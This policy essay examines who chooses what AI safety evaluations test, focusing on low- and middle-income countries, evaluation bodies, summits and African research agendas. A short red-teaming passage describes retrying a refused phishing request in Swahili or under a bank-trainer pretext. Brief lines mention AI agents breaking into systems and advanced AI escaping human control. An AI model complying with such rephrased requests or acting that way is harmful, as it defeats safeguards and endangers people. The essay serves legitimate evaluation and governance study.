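# Who decides what AI safety tests look for: the part played by low- and middle-income countries

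## What does it mean to set an AI safety evaluation agenda?

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI system for harmful behaviour, dangerous abilities or unsafe effects in use. Developers test their own models, several governments have set up institutes to run tests, and universities, charities and auditing firms run others. No test covers every harm, language and place, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of African evaluation projects and of joint tests among governments, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) write that the developers under test and institutions in a few well-resourced countries control most of what a rigorous evaluation needs. People in poorer countries use many of the same systems, often in languages and settings that the testers do not know. How much say these people and their institutions have in that choice, and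 how much they should have, is disputed.

A benchmark, one of several kinds of evaluation, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. TruthfulQA, for instance, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and a model scores well by not repeating the mistake. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, for the Brookings Institution, objects that TruthfulQA relies on knowledge of American law, political history and culture.

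In red-teaming, testers play the part of an attacker or a careless user and try to make the system misbehave, changing their approach as they go instead of following a fixed list of questions. For example, a tester might ask in English for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords. If that fails, the tester might try again in Swahili, or claim to be training bank staff.

An audit is a structured, documented examination of one particular system by someone other than its builder. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit from Brazil of Robot Laura, software that predicts which hospital patients are about to get worse. By 2021, Robot Laura had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits across 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit from Eticas, the organisation behind *Open Veins*,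 and the auditors found gaps in how patients' data was protected and in how the predictions fitted into the hospitals' decisions.

Benchmarks and red-teaming mostly concern model risk, which is harm that stems from what a model can do. An audit can also detect deployment risk, which is harm that stems from how and where people use a system. For example, a nurse might never see the system's alert, or the ward might not have the equipment to respond to it.

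### The decisions inside a test

An evaluation agenda is the set of decisions about which harms, systems, languages and settings to test, how to test them, who does the testing, and what happens as a result. It involves eight decisions: naming the harm, choosing the system, writing the tasks, setting the scoring, running the test, interpreting the result, publishing it and acting on it. A different person can make each one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a health ministry in East Africa offers pregnant women and new mothers a chatbot that answers questions by text message in Swahili. A local start-up built the service on a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that it rents from an American developer, and a foreign foundation pays for it all.

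Setting an evaluation agenda starts with deciding what counts as harm. The developer already has a list, written for all its customers, and dangerous medical advice is probably on it. The ministry might add that the chatbot will reassure some women who should go to a clinic, and they will stay at home. A woman who shares a phone with her husband might point out that a stored message could reveal a pregnancy or an HIV test, which neither the developer nor the ministry had thought of. Nobody is likely to test for that unless she, or someone who has talked to her, helps write the list. Real lists of harms also differ depending on who draws them up. *Astra* (2026), a risk framework for India, argues that safety categories there must include caste, religion and geography, because the biases of global AI systems map poorly onto Indian social hierarchies.

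Setting an agenda also means choosing which system to test. The finished chatbot differs from the rented model because the start-up has added its own instructions, perhaps some ministry leaflets, and a message format that cuts off long answers. A good result for the model is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot. The start-up can open the chatbot to testers, but only the model's developer can show them its inner workings or an unreleased version. An owner can also refuse access entirely. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records about the same person across databases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that Amnesty got no access and published its method and its human rights findings instead.

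Somebody has to write an evaluation's questions, and translating an English set is cheaper than writing a new one. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, built its Uhura benchmark by translation, and Adan and colleagues warn that this risks bringing in Western assumptions. Midwives who wrote a Swahili set from scratch would probably include other topics, such as fasting while breastfeeding or taking a herbal remedy with malaria tablets, and use the abbreviated spelling of text messages. Even local content can be collected from a distance. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research used desk research to gather herbal remedies from ten African countries for a medical evaluation, and none of the paper's authors had an African affiliation.

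A small change in the scoring rule can reverse the verdict. Say the set has 500 questions, of which 25 describe an emergency such as heavy bleeding. The chatbot answers all 475 routine questions well and recognises 5 of the emergencies. It scores 96 per cent on a simple average but 20 per cent on emergencies alone. Whoever picks the rule usually also picks who applies it, which could be a Swahili-speaking nurse or an automated judge, a second AI model that marks the answers far more cheaply but may itself be poor at Swahili.

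Running the test requires access to the model, computing power and money, and whoever supplies these can often withdraw them. Masakhane ran Uhura on OpenAI and Anthropic models through their commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. In the invented case, the start-up could ask its chatbot 500 questions in an afternoon, but repeating them every time the developer updates the model is harder, because the start-up may not hear of the update and the foundation's grant may have run out.

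Whether a result of 20 per cent on emergencies is a reason to close the service depends on the comparison. The developer might compare it with a rival model, the ministry with a district where the nearest nurse is half a day's walk away, and the midwives with what a trained health worker would say over the phone. These comparisons lead to different conclusions, so it matters who interprets the result. In a study from Barcelona, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria contributed fetal ultrasound scans, and ten African clinicians and researchers are co-authors for collecting images. According to Adan and colleagues, no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. They add that the study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a need for expensive hardware cannot explain why African institutions had no part in that work.

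Publication of results tends to depend on a contract. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a Latin American country's child-welfare system, which scores 3.9 million children for risk, and concluded that in practice the system detected poverty. The report was never released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard disclosed its findings six years later without naming the country, and readers have to take the auditors' word for them. In the Swahili case, the ministry, the foundation and the developer could each insist on a clause that lets them withhold results, but the women who use the chatbot have no contract with the testers.

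A public result leads to change only if somebody has both the power and a reason to act on it. The ministry can suspend the service, the foundation can withhold its next payment, the start-up can pass every mention of bleeding to a human nurse, and the developer can retrain the model, but none of them has to unless a law or contract requires it. In Buenos Aires, it took a court case. Two civil-society groups brought a constitutional challenge against the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives, and in 2022 court-ordered examinations showed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. The court ruled the system unconstitutional. Timing also limits what a result can change. Adan and colleagues looked at five African benchmarking projects and found no record that any of them had access to a model before its release, so the evidence arrived after the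 developer had decided to release it.

Some of these decisions matter more than others. A midwife who writes fifty excellent questions has shaped the test, but if somebody else chose the list of harms and the scoring rule, her questions about privacy may not count towards the score. Adan and colleagues distinguish setting the rules of an evaluation from contributing tasks, data or languages within rules that others set. They count both as "design authority", as distinct from "infrastructure authority", which is control of computing power, data, funding and model access.

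### Which countries count as low- and middle-income

Low- and middle-income countries are those below the World Bank's threshold for high income. On 1 July each year the Bank sorts economies by the previous year's gross national income (GNI) per person, adjusted to smooth out exchange-rate swings. The current brackets, shown below, apply until the end of June 2027 and come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The examples come from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a country list from an American accreditor of pharmacy schools.

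| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Kenya, India |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, South Africa, China |
| High | more than $14,375 | Singapore, Chile, United Kingdom |

The label informs which countries can get development aid and concessional loans (loans on easier terms than the market offers), according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Other organisations use it too. ACPE, for example, sorts countries into three tiers that follow the Bank's groups.

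The choice of term also changes how many poorer countries are counted as taking part in AI testing. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), a group of government testing offices known until late 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that the Network has two members from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, speakers at the launch of a Global South research network on AI safety mentioned only Kenya. Singapore is a high-income country, so a count by income would also include only Kenya. "Global South" and "Global Majority" are political terms with no fixed membership. Okolo includes the Middle East in the Global Majority, and with it the United Arab Emirates, another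 rich state with large investments in AI.

The income classes also have defects. China is in the upper-middle group although some of the world's leading AI developers are Chinese, so a middle-income country can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A country can also change class with little change in how its people live. Togo rose from low to lower-middle income in July 2026, and the World Bank says the deciding factor was a census that cut the estimated population by 11.7 per cent. National averages also don't show who makes decisions within a country.

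### Whose voice is it?

In the Swahili case, the government is the ministry that offers the service. A regulator, such as a data protection authority, may be able to order changes or stop it. University researchers can design and publish tests, and civil-society groups can campaign or sue, as two did in Buenos Aires. The firms are the American developer and the local start-up, whose interests diverge when one blames the other for a bad answer. Data workers translate the questions and label the answers. Adan and colleagues note that much of this labour takes place in the Global South and that the workers have little control over how it is used. The people affected include the women who text the chatbot and their children, who don't use it themselves.

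Governments have discussed AI safety at a series of summits, listed with their hosts in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026). The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024 and France in Paris in February 2025. India then hosted a summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 (Research ICT Africa, *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*). The United Nations began a separate series of meetings, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and plans a second session in New York in May 2027.

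A delegate at such a meeting represents a government, and that government's own system may be the one that most needs testing. The ministry in the example chose the chatbot, announced it and would have to explain a bad result. The child-welfare system that Eticas audited was also national, and it scores children, who are too young to vote.

Governments and other groups also have different priorities. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), which carries the UN's announcement. This is fair evidence that governments want something different from firms, researchers and campaigners, but poor evidence of what affected people want, because the submissions came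 from whoever chose to write, and a new mother with a basic phone is unlikely to have been among them. The UN registration page for Geneva had categories for Government, Private Sector, Academia and Others, but none for people affected by AI systems. Civil-society groups can come closer to representing these people by interviewing users or taking their cases to court. But those groups are unelected, so they lack the claim to speak for citizens that a freely elected government has.

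## Who has a seat where the agenda is set?

AI developers choose most of the tests on their own models, and governments, scientists and campaigners try to influence those choices through several international bodies. Low- and middle-income countries are well represented in the bodies that discuss AI, but they have only one seat in the body whose members run tests together.

### Ten members and one seat

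That body is the Network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among them. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists all ten members, as does the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which followed a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The Network does not appear to have announced a new member since.

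The December press release also announced that the Network was dropping the word "safety" from its name and that the UK would be its coordinator. The UK government says the coordinator helps shape how members measure AI systems, and it does not claim any power to overrule them.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, one more than either official list. They also call the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on advanced AI, the Network's first report, but leaders at the Bletchley Park summit mandated it in November 2023, a year before the Network existed. They may have confused the two because the UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Network and also provides part of the Report's secretariat. Neither mistake undermines their main complaint that the new safety institutes look at frontier models and not at systems already in use.

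The Network's members can decide what to test together and advise other testers. In July 2026 they finished their first guidance on good practice, which is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who did not build the model. It covers how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep results comparable. The guidance is voluntary, but a testing group in Lagos that wants a foreign funder to trust its results would have good reason to follow it.

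Individual members also published papers. Singapore's paper is about testing a whole AI system as people use it, which is closer to deployment risk than most of the Network's work. France's paper is about how to test when money, time and computing power are short. It recommends first asking what decision the result will inform and which results would change that decision.

Members don't have to take part in every Network activity. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues note that the United States stayed out of the third, in July 2025.

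### Advisers and writers

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research for governments, so it can affect which risks officials think are worth testing for, although it involves no new tests. The contributor lists in the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) let readers count the countries that nominated advisers and the writers' institutions.

The advisory panel has nominees from 29 named countries, plus the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The United States is not among the 29 countries. Eleven of them were low- or middle-income when the Report came out in February 2026: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. That is 38 per cent, a far larger share than in the Network.

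The writing team has 33 members under the chair, Yoshua Bengio. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, gives an affiliation in a low- or middle-income country. Two are independent, and nearly all the others work at institutions in North America and Europe. None lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Affiliations don't show where people grew up or what they know, so this count doesn't measure the range of perspectives on the team. The 24 senior advisers include three from universities in middle-income countries: two at Tsinghua in China and one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. The outside reviewers included African organisations, among them Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya.

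The difference matters because the writers make the decisions. The national nominees gave "technical feedback only", which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio writes that this followed extensive consultation and avoids overlap with a new UN scientific panel. The Report doesn't record which countries' nominees supported or opposed the change.

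### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Anyone qualified can answer an open call, then the Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints the members.

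The resolution asks for a balance of regions and of men and women. It allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so the panel must include at least 20 nationalities. Regional balance does not guarantee balance by income, because a Chilean counts towards Latin America and a Singaporean towards Asia, though both come from high-income countries.

Like the Safety Report, the panel assesses existing research. It produces a yearly summary for the Global Dialogue and has no mandate to tell governments what to do.

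| Body | Size | Low- and middle-income countries | What it can decide about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | 10 members | 1 (Kenya) | What members test together, and what they advise other testers to do |
| Safety Report, advisory panel | 29 countries and 3 organisations | 11 countries | Nothing directly; nominees comment on drafts |
| Safety Report, writers | 33 people | 1, by affiliation | Which risks and research the Report covers |
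| UN scientific panel | 40 people | No quota by income; regional balance required | Which research goes into a yearly summary |
| New Delhi summit | More than 90 countries signed the declaration | India hosted | Voluntary commitments |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | All may attend | Nothing binding |

### Does attendance bring influence?

Summits can affect testing indirectly. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the first two summits with the Safety Report, the creation of safety institutes in the UK and the US, and a promise by leading companies to publish plans for managing risk. A country or campaign group with a real say at a summit could therefore have some effect on what gets tested later.

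The New Delhi summit of February 2026 is the best case to examine because it was the most open of the four. It was the first held outside an OECD country, according to the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026), and the public could attend. India's government set up working groups beforehand and included civil-society sessions in the main programme. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, including the United States and China.

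The Global Network Initiative, which works with companies and campaigners on free expression and privacy, ran side events to the India AI Impact Summit with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. They paid for about 48 academics and civil-society experts from Global Majority countries to travel to the summit. Nearly 300 people came to their first event and more than 400 to their second, which had official status, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

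Staff of the two organisations were nevertheless disappointed. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) write in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society was increasingly invited to speak but remained largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions, which they call a "participation paradox". The organisers did not admit civil-society groups on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present.

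Being shut out for a day is weak evidence by itself, since governments usually agree on a declaration's text before their leaders arrive. Hickok and colleagues offer stronger evidence when they say that nobody had defined how a point made in a working group or side event could reach the declaration. The series also has no permanent secretariat and no system for checking whether governments and companies keep their promises. Hickok and colleagues think the declaration failed to address human rights, which had been a central concern of their own events.

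Their account has limits. They organised some of the events they describe and want a bigger role for groups like their own. They don't trace any particular proposal from a working group to the final text, so readers can't tell whether officials rejected it or never saw it.

India's government, by contrast, clearly had influence. Earlier summits had concentrated on frontier risks, safety research and AI in the public interest. In New Delhi, the focus moved to access to AI resources, national control over the technology and locally useful innovation. Hosting seems to have brought much more influence than attending, but the host's role is temporary. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and Hickok and colleagues worry that the new priorities will not last. Changing a summit's themes also does not by itself change what anyone tests.

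The Global Dialogue in Geneva had a more regular procedure. Under the UN resolution, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, sum up the discussion. The organisers consulted non-governmental groups online before the meeting and also collected written submissions. Neither the submissions nor the summary binds governments or developers.

Three days before the dialogue opened, two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published their demands in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They wanted an end to "AI extractivism", meaning an AI industry that depends on cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South. They also asked for corporate accountability, fairer rules on data and publicly owned computing power for the world. Their fifth demand was to apply a principle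 from climate agreements, under which all countries share a responsibility but richer ones carry more of it.

The coalitions thought the many AI summits had failed to deal with these problems. None of the five demands is about safety tests, although public computing power would give independent testers one of the things they lack. Giving these groups more seats might therefore change what the meetings discuss more than how the tests are designed.

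### Testing outside these bodies

Developers and independent researchers, rather than the Network or the UN, do most of the published testing for social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 developer reports, published when a model was released, with 248 later sources. Of those later sources, 211 came entirely from people outside the company that built the model.

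The researchers checked each report for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't cover and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and those from outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

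Some of that gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these seven subjects and accepted only peer-reviewed papers, whereas a developer scored zero for every subject its report left out. But the developers' omissions are striking even without the comparison. Half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, the best-covered subject, while 83 per cent had nothing on privacy and 92 per cent had nothing on working conditions.

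Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models, and the answers help to explain why. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." If that is typical, a country with few paying customers and no AI law has little influence over which tests a developer runs. Ten interviews can't show that it is typical, and the researchers say that few people from outside Europe and North America responded to their requests.

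Reuel and colleagues recorded the country of each model's developer but not of each outside evaluator. None of the developers in their sample was from Africa or Latin America. The study found that outside evaluators mostly test American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular, and that models from elsewhere get much less scrutiny.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a review of online platform audits that partly fills the gap. In that review, 65 per cent of authors had Western affiliations and 84 per cent of studies used Western samples. Platform audits differ from tests of AI models, so these figures are only a rough guide to who tests the models. But they suggest that moving tests from developers to independent researchers would not automatically move them to poorer countries.

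### The case for a small group

Shortly before the 2025 Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues argued that the most important decisions about advanced AI should stay with a small group. They argued that including every country would make agreements harder to reach and shift the forum's focus away from the most capable systems, which no other forum was dedicated to. They also pointed out that countries with fewer resources already took part in global institutions that discuss AI more broadly.

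One proposal would split the summits into two tracks. A core group would deal with the risks of advanced AI, choose the summit hosts and decide its own agenda. Countries might qualify for the core group through their technical ability, experts, regulations or authority over leading developers. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, and the host would set its agenda.

The paper's possible core group has 16 members, of which two, China and India, are middle-income countries. No African or Latin American country is on the list, not even Kenya, which is a member of the Network. The paper does call for the summits to draw on views from the Global South, but most of those countries would contribute from the second track.

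Security is another reason to keep a group small. Canada's safety institute argues in its paper for the Network that evaluators should be as open as possible but hold back some material, such as test data on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and new ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Each additional government with access to this material increases the risk of a leak.

The Network's record partly supports the argument that small groups work faster. Its members carried out three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, whereas the UN dialogue first met in July 2026 and will not meet again until May 2027. But the Network has not always been fast. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the third, and the Network took 20 months to finish its first guidance on good practice.

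Okolo and Raji make the main argument on the other side in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), where they describe how rules written by a few rich countries spread to everyone else. The EU's data protection law became a model for other countries, and its AI law may become one too, even though the countries that copy such laws may have different social norms and less capacity to enforce them. Okolo and Raji add that economic power and power over the rules reinforce each other, so a country left out for lack of expertise is likely to fall further behind. Their examples are laws and principles, not tests, but guidance for evaluators could spread in the same way.

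Technical ability also doesn't explain who is in the Network today. China isn't a member, though it has some of the world's leading developers, and Kenya is a member without having any. Velasco and colleagues warn that China might feel excluded if the summits relied too heavily on the Network. Political trust evidently affects membership, and if so, a lack of laboratories is not a sufficient reason to keep other countries out.

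The arguments from expertise and security are also stronger for some decisions than for others. A government needs skilled staff and secure computers to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but not to point out that a health chatbot could expose a woman's pregnancy to her husband or that nobody has tested the chatbot in Swahili. The Network could keep its most dangerous test data among a few members and still let many more countries help decide which harms and languages to test.

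Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further and call for a global system of AI safety and governance centred on the UN. They argue that the risks cross borders and no country can avoid them alone. Their report comes from the World Internet Conference, and most of its contributors work at Chinese institutions. China, which is outside the Network, would gain from moving these decisions to the UN.

The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Zeng also co-wrote the proposal for a core group, although according to the paper, not all 30 authors agree with every recommendation. A small group for frontier risks could exist alongside a UN forum for everything else. Most low- and middle-income countries would then have a say in the UN forum, but the core group would decide how to handle the risks of the most capable models, including models that people in those countries use.

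## Do lower-income countries want different risks tested?

More seats for low- and middle-income countries would change the tests only if those countries wanted something different tested. Liz Orembo, who works on international policy at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, thinks the present agenda misses much of what harms Africans. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that most international efforts measure model risk, such as a model's ability to deceive people or help with a biological attack, while many of the harms Africans experience are deployment risks.

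Her examples are ordinary technologies: a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity programme that citizens can't realistically refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. She names no particular country or product. She writes that the same model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a new place, because the relationships around it have changed.

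Orembo also thinks that common safety measures assume a country with working courts, a strong data protection authority and a free press. In such a country, a developer's transparency report is useful because somebody can act on what it reveals, but the same report may achieve nothing where those institutions are missing.

She calls frontier risks "legitimate concerns" and wants Kenya to be able to evaluate imported frontier systems, so her complaint is about how much attention these risks get relative to others. That complaint applies more to the government institutes than to independent researchers, who Reuel and colleagues found publish many tests of social harms.

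### What the delegates asked for in Geneva

Orembo supports her case with speeches that Pakistan, South Africa and Costa Rica gave in the safety session on 7 July. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript with no official status, gives a fuller account of what they wanted.

Pakistan's delegate said that a few states and firms set the standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, through safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. The delegate wanted countries to develop safety norms under the UN instead. The delegate also said that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess, and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise so that poorer countries could check safety claims themselves.

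Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. In her view, the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks and languages testers examine. She wanted global evaluations to include Indigenous and Creole languages, among others. She also proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes and multilingual test methods before the 2027 dialogue.

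According to Orembo, South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. That demand isn't in the transcript, but part of the speech seems to be missing, since one sentence begins with "Otherwise" and nothing before it fits. The rest of the transcript is about using AI for economic transformation and making AI governance better coordinated and more inclusive.

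None of the three asked for less frontier testing or named a harm that should replace frontier risks on the agenda. They mainly wanted more power over the tests and more capacity to run them. Bangladesh's delegate gave a longer list of dangers, including cyber threats, poisoned training data, bias and deepfakes. The list overlaps partly with the concerns of frontier laboratories and partly with Orembo's.

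Other statements from Geneva put even less emphasis on testing. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on four matters: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It also warns of growing dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on a country's own data.

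### What the African agenda contains

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific about risks. Most of its 25 authors work at African organisations, and five list institutions in Europe or Canada. The paper takes its three categories of risk from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which it describes as the gold standard in the field, and gives African examples of each.

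| Category | Risks that Segun and colleagues include | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, manipulation of opinion, foreign influence, military use, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls | AI-altered audio spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections |
| Malfunction | Unreliable systems, bias | Power cuts could interrupt a diagnostic tool while a clinic is using it |
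| Systemic risk | Lost jobs, environmental damage | Discarded AI hardware could add to electronic waste in Ghana |

The borrowed categories cover some different risks here. "Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, but Segun and colleagues use the phrase in the heading of a passage about autonomous drones, armed groups that might hijack military AI, and extremist propaganda. Their list has no entry for biological weapons, one of the main subjects of frontier testing.

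Segun and colleagues make five proposals: a policy based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, and a yearly African Union forum. The early-warning system would come with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. The institute would test locally developed models. They also want the institute to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, so their agenda adds to frontier testing rather than replacing it.

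Segun and colleagues drew these priorities from a review of research, news reports, national AI strategies and the African Union's continental strategy. They describe no survey or public consultation. The priorities are therefore expert opinion about what Africa needs, which could differ from what most Africans would choose.

Their main statistic comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose publisher employs seven of the authors. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index, or 26.8 per cent, had any recorded activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data cover only November 2021 to November 2023. They also can't show whether governments with no recorded activity don't care about AI safety or care but have nobody to work on it.

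### Why frontier risks matter to poorer countries

Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the African agenda, has also made a detailed case for more attention to the frontier. He coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) considered the part that Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic AI risks.

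Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made the fuller argument a year later in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They were concerned with systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and expected them within five to ten years if developers kept adding data and computing power. Many Global South countries have weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour, and the paper describes how highly capable AI could worsen each of these problems.

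In the economic case, AI first replaces people in jobs that rich countries have moved abroad, such as telemarketing and IT support. Better robots then replace manual workers too. Companies move the work back to rich countries, poorer countries lose export income, and most of the gains go to the countries that build AI. This would affect many people. Segun and colleagues cite an industry association's figure of almost two million digital workers in Kenya alone.

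Abungu and Iradukunda's team also expect deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, stronger manipulation and greater pressure on cultures that already have little global influence. The sixth danger they describe is that developers fail to make advanced AI act in line with human values, which could lead to mass death or human extinction. No country could avoid that by staying out of AI development. They conclude that general concern about AI is not enough, and that anyone who cares about people in the Global South should try to influence how companies develop the most capable systems.

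Cyberattacks are a simpler example of a risk that crosses borders. An attacker in one country can use a model built in another to break into a hospital in a third. AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. Segun and colleagues point out that AI programming tools can find weaknesses in government websites, which are often poorly protected. A ministry with two security engineers will probably take longer to recover from an attack than one with two hundred. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, although that total doesn't show how many involved AI or did damage.

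Speakers in Geneva made similar points. Concordia AI, from Beijing, warned that a failure by an AI agent in one country could disrupt infrastructure or supply chains in another. The Safety Report's lead writer told delegates that AI might also make biological weapons attacks easier to carry out. An outbreak from such an attack would be especially hard to contain in countries with few hospital beds and little vaccine production.

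But a country can benefit from frontier tests without running any. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published before the Bletchley Park summit, reports an argument that only a few countries need to coordinate, because they produce most of the leading technology. On that view, Uganda could leave the hacking tests to the British and American institutes and spend its money on something else.

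This works only if the few countries doing the testing cover what matters to everyone and share their results. Orembo notes that the institutes' access to frontier models depends on voluntary arrangements with companies. Pakistan's delegate objected to taking other countries' assurances on trust. A tester in London may have no reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Luganda. Uganda could reasonably let others do most of the testing and still ask for a say in what they test for.

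### Does a different harm need a different test?

Suffering different harms would justify a different evaluation agenda for poorer countries only if tests could detect those harms and somebody could use the results. The argument for a different agenda omits these conditions, and Orembo's own examples differ in whether they meet them.

The medical translation model is the easiest to test. Nurses could write a few hundred instructions in the neglected language and check whether the translations are safe to follow. Testing a credit-scoring system requires an auditor with access to the lender's records, who could compare refusals for informal workers and salaried employees with similar repayment histories. It doesn't take an AI evaluation to find that a welfare system has no appeal procedure or that citizens can't refuse a digital identity, and both problems call for a law or a court case. Better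 evaluations would therefore help with perhaps half of her examples.

A harm can also be worse in one country without needing a new test. According to Segun and colleagues, fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money. A model can clone a voice equally well in Accra and in London, so one test of that ability could serve both places. But the damage differs with how people send money and what checks the payment company makes. Ghana might therefore want a stricter limit on voice cloning or a separate test of the payment system.

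Orembo's point about weak institutions further complicates her case, because a careful local audit may change nothing in a country where no regulator can stop a harmful system. There, a test that leads the developer to fix a model before release might protect more people than one that finds the fault afterwards. This is a reason to do more model testing, in more languages, and it reduces the disagreement between the two sides.

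Model risk and deployment risk are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Of the six dangers in the 2024 paper by Abungu and his co-authors, only the last could come from the model itself. The other five depend on a government, an army or a company using AI in a country that is already vulnerable, and they become more serious as models improve. To assess these five, testers would need to know both what the model can do and how people in that country are likely to use it.

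### Money, staff and attention

Frontier testing and deployment testing compete less than they might, because much of what they need is different. A frontier test may require access to an unreleased model, a large amount of computing power and experts in weapons or hacking. A test of the Swahili chatbot for pregnant women, the invented case from earlier, requires midwives, the ministry's cooperation and time in clinics. Segun and colleagues say that a shortage of computing power makes complex automated tests of frontier models difficult for African groups. That shortage would do much less to hinder interviews with the women who use a chatbot.

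Skilled people are harder to share. Segun and colleagues write that experts in the diaspora, universities and civil-society groups do much of the work on AI safety in Africa. Some of the same researchers appear on more than one paper. Adan and Wiaterek, who led the study of independent evaluation, also co-wrote the African agenda, as did Abungu. If the pool is as small as this suggests, the time these researchers spend on frontier risks leaves them less time for deployment risks.

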